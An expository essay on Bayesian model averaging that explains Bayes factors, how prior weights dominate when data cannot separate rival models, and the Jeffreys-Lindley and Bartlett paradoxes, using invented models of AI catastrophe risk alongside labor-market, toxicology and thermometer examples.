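# Prior weights in Bayesian model averaging when evidence cannot separate rival models of AI catastrophe

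## How Bayesian model averaging sets its weights

Bayesian model averaging is a statistical method for combining the predictions of several rival models into one. Each model is a competing account of how an outcome comes about and gives its own probability for that outcome. The analyst assigns every model a starting weight, revises the weights using data, and then takes the weighted average of the models' predictions. Researchers use the method in ecology, economics and political science, where they often have data but do not know which variables belong in their equations.

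The arithmetic does not require much data, though, so an analyst can apply it even to questions with hardly any, such as how likely AI systems are to cause a catastrophe. One account of how AI will develop may put that probability at 1% and another at 50%, and there is no set of comparable past cases to check either against. An analyst who averages the two has to choose starting weights, and the result may depend more on that choice than on anything observed.

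### Models, parameter priors and marginal likelihoods

In statistics, a model assigns a probability to every possible set of data. Most models leave some quantities, called parameters, unspecified. For example, a model of a machine may give it the same chance of failing every test without specifying that chance. A Bayesian fills this gap with a parameter prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities within a single model.

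The model and its parameter prior together yield a marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the data that actually turned up, averaged over the parameter prior. For a model M with parameters θ and data D,

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

where the vertical bar reads "given". An invented case shows the calculation without the integral. Model 1 allows two failure rates for the machine, 10% and 30%, and its parameter prior gives each a probability of one half. The machine then fails two tests in a row. At a rate of 10% the probability of two failures is 0.01, and at 30% it is 0.09. The average of the two, 0.05, is Model 1's marginal likelihood. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that one averages here and does not maximize, so Model 1 gets no credit for the 0.09 it would have scored had its author known in advance that the rate was 30%.

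Model 2 fixes the failure rate at 20%, so it has no open parameter and its marginal likelihood is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25, is the Bayes factor for Model 1 against Model 2. The statistician Harold Jeffreys developed the idea in a 1935 paper and in his book *Theory of Probability*. The name seems to come from I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing with reaching the same method independently at about the same time.

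What makes the Bayes factor useful is the rule that follows from Bayes's theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Odds are one model's probability divided by the other's. An analyst who thought the two models equally likely before the tests (odds of 1) should now hold odds of 1.25 for Model 1, a probability of about 56%. An analyst who began at odds of 1 to 9 for Model 1, a probability of 10%, should move to 1.25 to 9, or about 12%. Both analysts multiply their starting odds by the same Bayes factor, 1.25, which is why Kass and Raftery treat the Bayes factor as the evidence itself, separate from anybody's opinion.

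They also offer a rough scale for the factor. A factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 3 and 20 is positive evidence, one between 20 and 150 is strong, and one above 150 is very strong. These labels are conventions, and the authors say the interpretation may depend on context. They cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should have to reach odds of 1,000 before it settles a criminal trial.

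The marginal likelihood can also be read as a running score for prediction. Both models gave the first failure a probability of 20%. After that failure, the 30% rate is three times as probable as the 10% rate within Model 1, so Model 1's forecast for a second failure rises to 25%, while Model 2's stays at 20%. Multiplying each model's successive forecasts gives its marginal likelihood, which is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for Model 1 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for Model 2. On this reading, the Bayes factor compares the models' forecasting records without assuming that either model is true.

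A model's weight also depends on the priors for its parameters. Kass and Raftery call this both good and bad, because a prior can carry real information about the parameters but is hard to set when there is no such information. A very vague prior can give a model a low weight even when one of its parameter values fits the data well. There is a long literature on this effect.

### The averaging formula

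With more than two models, the analyst gives each a prior weight, its probability before considering the data, and the prior weights sum to 1. Bayes's theorem turns them into posterior weights:

P(Mₖ | D) = P(D | Mₖ) P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(D | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ)

In words, multiply each model's prior weight by its marginal likelihood, then divide by the total of those products so that the results sum to 1 again. The averaged prediction for some outcome X is then

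P(X | D) = Σₖ P(X | D, Mₖ) P(Mₖ | D)

which is each model's own probability for X, times that model's posterior weight, added up. X has to mean the same thing in every model, or the sum is meaningless. If one model of AI catastrophe counts only human extinction and another counts any disaster with a million deaths, there is nothing to average.

The analyst therefore supplies two kinds of prior, the parameter priors inside the models and the prior weights across them. When there are only a few models, analysts usually weight them equally. Kass and Raftery call this "a natural choice" and add that other weights may reflect what the analyst already knows about the models' plausibility. The online textbook chapter *Bayesian model selection and averaging* also calls equal weights customary for two models, unless there are strong reasons to use others, such as data from a related experiment.

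### What the method was for

The averaging formula goes back at least to *Specification Searches*, a 1978 book by the economist Edward Leamer, though a review by Fragoso and Louzada (2015) cites a 1965 paper by Roberts for the practice of combining models' predictions. Leamer was responding to a problem he had seen as a graduate student at Michigan in the late 1960s. In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, he recalls that economists there built a large model of the economy in the basement by trying one equation after another, then went upstairs to teach a theory in which the right equation is known before anyone looks at the data. After a hundred trial models, the standard errors and significance tests they taught no longer meant what they were supposed to mean.

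The 1997 article *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging*, which introduced the technique to political scientists, reports that several common search strategies produced nominal p-values below 0.01 on random data, where the true p-values were 0.50. The 1999 tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, states what had become the standard complaint, that analysts pick one model and proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes their inferences over-confident and leads them to take bigger risks than they realize. The proposed remedy was averaging, which keeps uncertainty about the model in the final answer.

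Kass and Raftery give a good example of this from Irish schools. Two researchers followed a random sample of 11-year-olds from 1967 onward; 441 of them entered second-level education and 230 completed it. Kass and Raftery estimated how much better the odds of completion were at academic secondary schools than at vocational ones, for students of the same ability and social class. They fitted two versions of the same regression, which differed only in the curve that converts a student's score into a probability of finishing. For students high on both ability and class, the logit curve gave an odds ratio of 23, while the complementary log-log curve gave 91. Yet the data barely favored the complementary log-log version, with a Bayes factor of 3.7.

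Under equal prior weights, a factor of 3.7 gives the second version a posterior weight of 3.7 / 4.7, or 79%. The published average has a median of 77 and a 95% interval from 13 to 314. Averaging worked as intended here, since the logit version alone would have given an interval from 10 to 52 and missed most of that range. But an analyst who started at four to one in favor of the logit version would have given the second version a posterior weight of 48% instead of 79%, using the same 441 students.

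### The assumption that one model is true

A model's posterior weight is the probability that it is the true model. In *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, Porwal and Raftery (2022) begin their formulas with the assumption that exactly one of the candidate models is true. This assumption enters the weight formula when the analyst divides by a total taken over only the listed models. The weights therefore sum to 1 whether or not any of those models is good, and an unlisted model has a weight of zero that no evidence can raise. If every listed model predicts badly, the least bad one can still receive a weight near 1.

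Critics have long objected that Bayesian model averaging assumes "truth in the model set," which they call unrealistic and philosophically untenable. Link and Barker (2006), writing for ecologists, defend the method against this objection. They also argue that anyone who uses model weights for prediction must interpret them as posterior probabilities of the models, however the weights were produced. Others disagree, and stacking, for example, chooses weights by how well the combined prediction scores on held-out data, without assuming that any of the models is true.

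Reading the Bayes factor as a forecasting record is of limited help here. It lets an analyst say that the second Irish regression predicted the data 3.7 times as well as the first without claiming that either is true. But to give the second a 79% probability, the analyst must again assume that one of the two is true.

### Three invented models of AI catastrophe

Suppose, as an invented example, that three rival models of how AI development will go share one definition of "catastrophe". The probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% under Model A, 10% under Model B and 50% under Model C. Before any evidence comes in, each model's posterior weight equals its prior weight.

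With equal weights the average is (1 + 10 + 50) / 3, or 20.3%. An analyst who finds A much the most plausible might choose weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and then the average is

0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.8%.

More than half of that figure (2.5 of the 4.8 percentage points) comes from Model C, which has a weight of only 5%. An analyst who assigned the same weights in reverse order would get 41.6%.

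Now suppose some evidence arrives that is twice as likely under C as under A or B, and that it changes only the weights, not each model's own probability of catastrophe. For the first analyst, C's weight doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 while the other two stay the same. The weights now total 1.05, and dividing each by that total gives posterior weights of about 0.762, 0.143 and 0.095. The average rises from 4.8% to 7.0%.

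| Prior weights on A, B, C | Average before the evidence | Average after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 41.6% | 45.3% |

The choice of weights changes the answer by about 37 points (down a column), while the evidence changes it by 2 to 7 points (across a row). The two opposed analysts both updated correctly on the evidence, but the gap between them grew from 36.8 points to 38.4.

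A factor of 2 is weak evidence, well within the range that Kass and Raftery consider barely worth mentioning. The first analyst would move from 4.8% to 41.6%, where the second began, only if the evidence were about 88 times as likely under C as under A or B. Kass and Raftery would class that as strong evidence, and it would have to come from observations about which the three models make clearly different predictions.

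Leamer thought the Bayesian approach implies that when the data are weak, the analyst's views about the context matter, and one person can legitimately conclude from a data set that executions deter murder while another concludes from the same data that they do not. He considered it a virtue of the method that it makes those views visible to readers. But a reader trying to learn how likely an AI catastrophe is, who sees 7.0% from one careful analyst and 45.3% from another, may fairly ask whether either average contains any information about AI beyond what the analyst already believed about A, B and C.

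## When data leave the weights where they started

An average of rival models can add to the analyst's starting opinion only if data move the weights. When all the Bayes factors are close to 1, the posterior weights stay close to the prior weights. This condition, called prior dominance, can arise in three ways. Two models may allow exactly the same data. They may allow different data, but the analyst may have too few observations to tell them apart. Or they may make nearly the same predictions about the cases observed so far and very different predictions about other cases.

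### Models that allow the same data

Economists often face this problem because they want to know about causes but can observe only results. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020), in *Uncertain Identification*, illustrate it with a simple labor market. Each period, an economist records how fast employment and wages grew. Two hidden shocks, one to the demand for workers and one to the supply, drive both series. The economist wants to know how much employment rises after a demand shock of standard size.

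In this setup the economist can learn only three numbers from the data: the variance of employment growth, the variance of wage growth and the covariance between them. But four unknown numbers connect the shocks to employment and wages, so many different labor markets would produce the same statistics, and more data would not help the economist choose among them. The economist has to add an assumption, and the paper compares two. The first is that employers' demand for workers does not depend on wages, and the second is that higher wages never increase demand or reduce supply.

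Some invented figures show how much the choice of model matters. Suppose employment growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.6 with wage growth. By the paper's formulas, a demand shock raises employment growth by 2 points in the first model and by 1.2 to 2 points in the second. If the correlation were −0.6, the first model would still give 2 points, but the second would give at most 1.6, so the two would contradict each other. Both models would fit the data perfectly in either case, because each can match any variances and any covariance.

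Giacomini and colleagues call such models indistinguishable. They prove that if the models also share a prior for the observable quantities (here the variances and the covariance), the weights never change. The marginal likelihood depends only on the observable quantities, so it is the same for both models and the Bayes factor is exactly 1. An economist who starts out 90% confident in the first assumption will still be 90% confident however much data arrive.

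The weights can move if one model rules out some patterns in the data that the other allows. Suppose the models share one underlying prior over the possible patterns, and each model cuts it down to the patterns it allows. Then a model's posterior weight is proportional to

prior weight × P(the true pattern is allowed | data) / P(the true pattern is allowed)

Suppose one model allows only half the patterns, as measured by the shared prior, and a rival allows all of them. The ratio that multiplies a model's prior weight is always 1 for the rival. For the restrictive model it cannot exceed 1 / 0.5 = 2, which it reaches once the data leave no doubt that the true pattern is in the allowed half. If the restrictive model starts with a weight of 10%, even unlimited data can raise that to at most 18% (0.2 / 1.1). If the true pattern is in the other half, the model's weight falls to zero. Data can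 therefore refute the restrictive model but can give it only limited support. For large samples, the paper proves that models inconsistent with the data lose all their weight, and that prior weights still matter among the remaining models however much data arrive.

Weights can also move when neither model rules anything out, because the two models have different priors for the observable quantities. In the paper's second scenario, one model has a full prior for how the labor market works, which an economist might base on earlier studies. That prior implies expectations about the variances and covariance of wages and employment, and the rival model has its own. In a large sample, the Bayes factor settles at the ratio of the two prior densities at the true values, so if one prior is three times as dense there, the factor approaches 3. This is little evidence about how labor markets work, because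 the factor favors the model whose prior contained the better guess about how much wages and employment vary, and an economist who preferred the other model could have made the same guess.

*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) makes the general point that a Bayesian can always analyze a model whose parameters the data cannot determine, provided the priors are proper, meaning that their probabilities add up to 1. For some quantities, however, the posterior distribution will be identical to the prior. With improper priors, the posterior may not be a probability distribution. If two indistinguishable models have the same prior for the observables, the data do not change the probability of one relative to the other. A reader therefore needs to see the prior weight as well as the posterior, because a posterior weight of 90% could come from the data or from the analyst's prior.

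AI catastrophe differs from the labor market because people would observe a catastrophe, at least if it left survivors. Models that give it probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% are therefore not strictly observationally equivalent. Strict equivalence is a bigger problem for questions about causes. For example, two models could agree about everything that will happen on the current path and still disagree about whether slowing AI development would have made it safer. For the probability of catastrophe itself, the main problem is that the relevant observations are few or come from the wrong setting.

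### How long it takes to tell two models apart

Suppose people can check every year whether a warning event has happened, such as an AI system causing a serious accident of some agreed kind. One model gives this event a 1% chance each year and another gives it 10%. If the event happens, it multiplies the odds for the 10% model by 10. A year without it multiplies the odds for the 1% model by 0.99 / 0.90, which is 1.1.

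Bayes factors from separate years multiply, so their logarithms add, and one can work out the average gain per year. If the 10% model is true, the average yearly gain in its favor is

0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.99) = 0.144

and if the 1% model is true, the average yearly gain in its favor is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.90) = 0.071

This expected log Bayes factor per observation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Bervoets, Faure and Renou define as the expected log of the ratio of two distributions' probabilities, with the expectation taken under the first distribution. Here the first distribution is the true model's, so the divergence is the average log of how many times more probable the true model made each outcome than the rival did, with each outcome weighted by its probability under the true model. It is zero only if the two models make identical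 predictions.

A Bayes factor of 20, where Kass and Raftery's "strong" evidence begins, has a natural logarithm of about 3.0. Dividing this by the yearly gains shows that the expected log reaches 3.0 after about 21 years if the 10% model is true and about 42 years if the 1% model is true. The average wait until the factor first passes 20 is about 27 years under the 10% model and 43 years under the 1% model. The wait under the 10% model is longer than 21 years because a single event multiplies the odds by 10 and often carries the factor well past 20.

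The wait is longer when the 1% model is true because only quiet years support it, and each one multiplies the Bayes factor in its favor by 1.1. If the 10% model is true, there is still a 35% chance that ten years will pass without an event, which would produce a Bayes factor of 2.6 in favor of the wrong model.

Models with closer probabilities take much longer to separate. For yearly chances of 5% and 10%, the expected log Bayes factor reaches the target after about 145 years if the higher figure is true and about 179 years if the lower one is. The evidence depends on the number of independent observations, however long they take to collect. If the original figures of 1% and 10% applied to each month instead of each year, 21 months would provide as much evidence as 21 years do now. But a hundred news reports of one accident count as only one observation.

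In the earlier invented example, the first analyst needed a Bayes factor of about 88 in favor of Model C to reach the second's starting average. If C gave the warning event a 10% chance each year, A and B gave it 1%, and C were right, evidence that strong would take about 31 years to build up. That wait might be acceptable for a slow-moving risk, but it is too long for a decision about AI that someone has to make this year.

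### Models that agree only where there are data

Toxicologists have faced a version of this problem for decades. Regulators want to know the risk to people from small doses of a chemical, and may care about risks as low as 1 in 100,000, which are too small for experiments to measure. In *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?*, Crump, Chen and colleagues (2010) calculate that if researchers expose 100 animals to a dose and none responds, the 95% upper bound on the risk is still about 3%, or 3,000 times as high as 1 in 100,000. So analysts fit a curve to the results at high doses and extend it to low doses.

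The extension depends heavily on the choice of curve. A committee of the US National Research Council had recommended a log-normal curve for describing how people vary in their sensitivity to a chemical. In *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009) compared the log-normal curve from the committee's example with another standard curve, the gamma. The two are close through most of the observable range, but at the dose where the log-normal curve gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, the gamma curve gives 1 in 100. Crump and colleagues chose the gamma curve only because it was mathematically convenient, and they found no convincing reason to expect any particular curve.

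They also checked whether real data favor the log-normal by fitting three curves to 198 data sets on how people's bodies take up and clear chemicals. The log-normal fit best in 38, the gamma in 77, and a third curve, the shifted log-gamma, in 83. In most cases the differences in fit were very small.

Model averaging is appealing here, and toxicologists have taken it up. *Model Uncertainty and Risk Estimation for Experimental Studies of Quantal Responses* (2005) proposed Bayesian model averaging for cases where the candidate curves give widely different risk estimates. Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026), in *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, include averaging in a method that follows guidelines from the World Health Organization and the European Food Safety Authority. A benchmark dose is the dose that produces a specified level of harm.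 If that level lies within the range of the data, the candidate curves should give similar answers and the weights will matter less.

At the low dose in the Crump example, equal weights on the two curves give an average risk of about 0.5%, which is half the gamma figure and 500 times the log-normal figure. If the data favor the log-normal by a factor of 2.5, the average falls to 0.29%. *Bayesian Dichotomous Analysis, including Model Averaging*, a guide to the US Environmental Protection Agency's software, uses a factor of that size as an example for two other curves. An analyst who instead started with a weight of 1% on the gamma curve would have an average of 0.011% before looking at any data. The change in prior weights therefore changes the average by a factor of about 45, compared with less than 2 for the data.

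Data from the right dose would easily distinguish the two curves. If about 300 people took that low dose and none fell ill, and no other cause of the illness affected the count, the Bayes factor for the log-normal curve would be 20. But nobody has such data, and it would be wrong to run the experiment. Even unlimited data from the observable range may not be a substitute. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam describe a curve that matches the log-normal exactly for all risks of 1% or more and then drops to zero at half the dose that carries a 1% risk. Data from above that point would give a Bayes factor of exactly 1 between the two, no matter how many people or animals the researchers studied.

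The 2010 paper by Crump, Chen and colleagues gives little reason to expect that a better understanding of the biology would settle the matter. It reviews about twenty years of attempts to model the steps by which a chemical causes disease. In a model of lung cancer in rats that breathed ceramic fibers, researchers had no data on how the dose affects the first mutation, so they had to assume a curve for that step. A quadratic curve and a linear one fit the tumor data about equally well, but at 1 fiber per milliliter of air the quadratic curve gave a risk about 100 times smaller. A far more ambitious model, of formaldehyde and cancer, drew on twenty years of research. Its developers put the human risk at relevant exposures at no more than 1 in a million and described their estimates as conservative. Later analysts made small changes to the assumed division or death rates of cells at an early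 stage of cancer, which did not meaningfully worsen the fit but raised the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude.

In both cases the more detailed model still relied on guesswork, but about the cell instead of the whole animal. A step-by-step model of AI catastrophe would have the same weakness if nobody had data on one of the steps.

Averaging can make it harder to notice that the data have not changed the weights, since it yields a single number that looks like a measurement. The *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, from a meeting on low-dose risk, discusses an older method in which regulators take a dose near the bottom of the observed range and divide it by safety factors, without calculating a risk. According to the report, the method's main advantage is that it communicates more effectively that any low-dose extrapolation is uncertain.

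### A decade without a catastrophe

The data on catastrophe itself so far consist of years without one. Suppose one model puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, and ten quiet years go by. The probability of that outcome is 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990, under the first model and 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, under the second. The Bayes factor is 1.09 in favor of the first model, so an analyst who started at even odds would now give it a weight of 52%.

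If one model puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, it would take about 331 consecutive years without a catastrophe to reach a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of the 0.1% model. A single catastrophe would immediately favor the 1% model by a factor of 10, but the purpose of estimating the risk is to avoid a catastrophe.

A decade without catastrophe would not separate models A, B and C much better. If their figures of 1%, 10% and 50% apply to the next fifty years, and the yearly risk in each model is constant, the probabilities of ten years without catastrophe are 99.8%, 97.9% and 87.1%. After such a decade, an analyst who gave the three models equal weights would lower C's weight from 33.3% to 30.6%. The two opposed analysts would lower it from 5% to 4.4% and from 80% to 78%.

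All of this assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it may not be. Toxicologists call the extreme alternative a threshold model. The National Academies describe it as one in which exposure below some critical level adds no risk. An account of AI catastrophe can work the same way, with systems posing no danger of catastrophe below some level of capability and a great deal above it. If no system has reached that level, a decade without a catastrophe cannot separate this account from one in which AI is safe at every level, because such a decade has a probability of 1 under both.

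Years without a catastrophe can even raise the average estimate of future risk. Take three models with equal weights: a steady risk of 1% a year, no risk ever, and no risk until systems pass a level nobody has reached, followed by 20% a year. The average risk for the first year above that level is (1 + 0 + 20) / 3, or 7.0%. After ten years below that level without a catastrophe, correct updating slightly lowers the weight on the steady model and raises the weights on the other two equally. The average risk for the first year above the level then rises to 7.2%.

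Data on trends in AI may help forecast when systems will reach a given level of capability, but that doesn't necessarily help predict what happens afterward. To separate the rival models, an analyst would have to find something observable now, perhaps in the behavior of weaker systems, that the models predict differently. The models' proponents would have to state those predictions in advance.

### Whether the priors wash out

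A common reply to worries about priors is that people who keep updating on the same data end up agreeing, even if they started with different priors. This reply rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out the theorem and its proof.

Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of observations, with probability distributions P and Q over the whole stream. Suppose also that any event with probability zero under P has probability zero under Q, a condition called absolute continuity. After n observations, each person has a forecast for the rest of the stream. Let dₙ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any one event. Then dₙ provably shrinks to zero with probability 1 under Q. If the condition holds in both directions, the same is true under P. Miller and Sanchirico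 (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, describe the condition more simply as agreement on which events are possible.

Without this condition, the result can fail completely. If one person is certain a coin lands heads exactly half the time and another is certain it lands heads 60% of the time, no number of flips will change either mind, and they will always disagree about whether the long-run share of heads will be one half. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a version of the theorem in terms of betting. If two forecasters' predictions don't converge, someone can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against the forecasts.

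For AI catastrophe, agreement about what is possible is probably the smallest difficulty, since few careful analysts would put its probability at exactly zero. The requirement of endless shared data is harder to meet. The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit, and convergence can be slow even in favorable conditions. A QuantEcon lecture simulates two people who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. (With a fixed coin like this, convergence follows from a related theorem, not from Blackwell and Dubins.) After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. But dₙ, which started at 0.99, is still 0.23, so they differ by 23 percentage points on some claims about the coin's future. By the lecture's approximation, dₙ would take about 14,000 flips to fall to 0.05.

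Nobody will observe 14,000 trials of advanced AI, and a large enough catastrophe would end the trials and kill the people observing them. The betting version has a similar problem, because a bet can't discredit anyone until it is settled, and the winner of a bet on human extinction could never collect.

For a one-time event, the theorem can hold without helping. Suppose two analysts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen before 2100. Whatever their priors, they will agree in 2100 if both are still alive, because they will know whether it happened. Their opinions will have merged, as the theorem implies, but too late for the forecast to be useful.

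And the theorem covers only opinions about what people will observe. Suppose two economists share a prior for the variances and the covariance in the two models of the labor market, but one gives the first model a weight of 90% and the other gives it 10%. Their forecasts of employment and wages are identical before the first observation, so dₙ is zero from the start and they satisfy the theorem. But they will remain 80 percentage points apart on the probability that the first model is true, however much data they collect.

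## Vague parameter priors and the paradoxes of Lindley and Bartlett

When observations do bear on the rival models, the weights change, but not always because one model fits better. An analyst who knows little about a model's free parameter will often choose a vague prior, which covers a very wide range of values, in the hope that the data will determine the result. This usually works for estimating the parameter within that model. But when the analyst compares the model with others, the width of the prior can affect the model's weight more than the data do.

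### A thermometer that may read wrong

Suppose an engineer compares a thermometer with a perfect reference n times. Each difference, in degrees, is the thermometer's constant bias plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known standard deviation s.

Model M0 fixes the bias at zero. Model M1 leaves it free, and its parameter prior is also normal, centered on zero with standard deviation t. A small t concentrates this prior on small biases, and a large t makes it vague.

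The average of the n differences, x̄, holds all the information about the bias. Under M0 the average differs from zero only through random error, so its variance is s²/n. Under M1 the unknown bias adds to the spread, and the variance is s²/n + t². A normal curve with mean zero and variance v has this height at x̄:

exp(−x̄²/2v) / √(2πv)

The Bayes factor for M0 against M1 is the height of M0's curve at the observed average, divided by the height of M1's curve there. Putting in the two variances and simplifying gives

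BF₀₁ = √(1 + n t²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × n t²/(n t² + s²))

where z = x̄√n/s is the observed average measured in standard errors. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives the same formula for s = 1.

The square root compares the widths of the two curves. M1 spreads its probability more widely than M0, so its curve is lower near the center. This factor always favors M0 and grows without limit as t increases. The exponential depends on how far the observed average lies from zero, its expected value under M0. It favors M1 unless the average is exactly zero, but it never falls below exp(−z²/2), however large t becomes.

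Now let the engineer make 100 comparisons with a random error of 1 degree, and let the average difference be 0.25 degrees. The standard error is 0.1, so z is 2.5. A conventional significance test would reject a bias of zero, with a p-value of 0.012. The exponential can favor M1 by a factor of at most 23. With equal prior weights, the results are:

| M1's prior standard deviation t | BF₀₁ | M0's posterior weight | M1's estimate of the bias | Averaged estimate of the bias |
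|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0.46 | 31% | 0.248 | 0.170 |
| 10 degrees | 4.4 | 81% | 0.250 | 0.046 |
| 100 degrees | 43.9 | 98% | 0.250 | 0.006 |

*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) derives the standard formula for a normal mean, which gives M1's estimate. With a prior centered on zero, the formula multiplies the observed average by n t²/(n t² + s²), which is close to 1 in all three rows. The choice of t therefore barely changes M1's estimate, but averaging the two models gives an estimate 30 times smaller at t = 100 than at t = 1, from the same hundred readings.

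M0 fits no better in the last row than in the first, since 0.25 degrees is still 2.5 standard errors from zero, but M1's prediction has changed. At t = 100, the prior gives less than a 1% chance that the bias is within one degree of zero, so the observed result is very improbable under M1. Few people who know anything about thermometers believe that such a small bias is so unlikely, but an author who chose t = 100 out of caution has built that assumption into the model.

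Narrowing the prior raises M1's weight only until t = 0.23, where the Bayes factor favors M1 most and M0's weight is 15%. At smaller values of t, M1 becomes harder to distinguish from M0, and the weights move back toward 50%. Lovric uses "flip point" for the width at which the two models tie, which is 2.26 degrees for these data. Analysts using t = 2 and t = 3 would disagree about which model the readings favor, though neither would find the evidence strong.

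### Two different limits

The formula depends on n and t only through z and n t²/s². If z stays fixed, taking 100 times as many readings therefore has the same effect on the Bayes factor as multiplying t by ten. These changes describe very different situations, but writers often conflate them under the name "Jeffreys-Lindley paradox".

*A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) considers results that stay only just significant at the 5% level (z = 1.96) as the number of observations grows. With equal prior weights and a uniform prior for the free mean, the posterior weight on the fixed value was 16% after 10 observations, 37% after 100, about 50% after 300 and 85% after 10,000. With enough observations, a test can reject a hypothesis at the 5% level while a Bayesian gives the same hypothesis a probability of 95%.

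If z stays the same as n grows, the observed average shrinks. In the thermometer case with t = 1, a z of 2.5 after 10,000 readings means an average of 0.025 degrees, and M0's weight is 81%. That average is a poor match for M0 but a worse one for M1, under which biases are typically around a degree.

Lindley's main example was a set of telepathy experiments in which subjects guessed cards with a one in five chance of success. He calculated that a result just significant at the 5% level would leave an open-minded reader's belief in chance unchanged after 48 trials, but raise it to 95% after 1,600. One subject, a Mrs Stewart, had 9,410 successes in 37,100 trials, compared with about 7,420 expected by chance. For her, the posterior probability of chance was of the order of 10⁻¹⁴⁰, and Lindley called the evidence for her powers "rather strong." Strictly, the calculation is evidence only against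 a success rate of one in five. Badly shielded cards or false records would also produce a higher rate, and the comparison did not include either as a separate model.

Harold Jeffreys had found the effect more than twenty years earlier. Lindley credited him but thought he had not emphasized it. Wagenmakers and Ly (2022) disagree in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, tracing the effect through 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published between 1935 and 1957. In a table from 1936, an estimate must be 1.36 standard errors from zero with 10 observations, 2.04 with 100 and 2.96 with 10,000 before the data support including it in an equation. Jeffreys thought the threshold should rise because, when an analyst picks one value out of a long range to match the data, the comparison should allow for that selection. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) also attributes the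 paradox to how the threshold grows with the sample, and does not treat it as a defect in either Bayesian or frequentist statistics.

The second limit concerns the width of the prior. Later in 1957 the statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed out that Lindley had left out the length of the interval his uniform prior covered, a length that multiplies the Bayes factor (Cousins 2014, *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*). Lindley's figures are right for an interval one unit long, but for an interval ten units long, the weight after 100 observations would be 85% instead of 37%. Bartlett remarked that this made the posterior probability "much more arbitrary."

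In Bartlett's limit the data stay fixed and only the prior changes. Any data will favour M0 if t is large enough, and the stronger the evidence against M0, the larger t must be. With 100 observations, Lovric's flip point is 0.24 at z = 1.5, 2.26 at z = 2.5 and 9.00 at z = 3. The same formula gives about 27,000 at z = 5, the level particle physicists require to announce a discovery. Nobody would choose a prior that wide for a thermometer by accident. The arbitrariness is therefore worst when the evidence is modest, because a seemingly harmless change of prior can then reverse the result.

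If the average difference stays at 0.25 degrees as readings accumulate, M1 overtakes M0 after 69 readings when t = 1 and after 235 when t = 100. By 1,000 readings z is 7.9, and M0's weight is below one in ten billion even at t = 100. Robert (2013) points out in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that z does not stay fixed as n grows. It grows without limit if M1 is true and the bias is not zero, and it keeps varying around zero if M0 is true, so the Bayes factor eventually favors whichever model is true.

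So the vague prior only delays the answer for an engineer who can take another 200 readings. It is a more serious problem for models of AI catastrophe, because there is so little data.

### What the dispute means for model weights

Statisticians and philosophers have long argued about whether the paradox discredits significance tests, Bayes factors or neither. Some of that argument matters for model averaging because it concerns what a posterior weight means, but much of it does not.

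In a 2013 article that Robert answers, Aris Spanos argued that Bayes factors are open to a "fallacy of acceptance," in which people take a failure to find evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it. In the same journal that year, Jan Sprenger gave the example of a test for extrasensory abilities that produced a p-value of 0.003 but a Bayes factor of 12 in favor of chance. At equal prior weights, that Bayes factor gives chance a posterior weight of 92%. Spanos would object to reading this as good evidence that only chance was at work.

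Robert replies that a Bayes factor compares the fixed value with one particular alternative, averaged over one particular prior. This defends the arithmetic but also limits what anyone can conclude from the weight. In the thermometer case, M0's 98% means that a bias of zero predicted the readings far better than a bias drawn from a range of a hundred degrees either way, so it should not reassure someone who wants to know whether the thermometer has a small bias.

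Robert also denies that Bartlett's limit is paradoxical. An analyst who keeps widening the prior under M1 commits to no value, and the prior probability near the values that fit the data falls toward zero. Robert thinks it reasonable that such a model should lose to one with a definite value. He concludes that analysts should have a realistic alternative or not run the comparison. He also adopts Sprenger's view that the point of a test is to guide a decision, which gives the analyst a practical reason to work out what the alternative is.

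Cousins, a physicist, attributes the surprise partly to textbooks that introduce the Bayes factor as if only the prior odds involved opinion. Physicists and statisticians used to estimating parameters also expect priors to matter less as data accumulate, but the width of M1's prior multiplies the Bayes factor by the same amount at any large sample size. Cousins accepts that this effect can be useful because it penalizes imprecise theories, a penalty statisticians call the Ockham factor after the principle that favors simple explanations. He still thinks the effect needs scrutiny, even when it is too weak to reverse the result.

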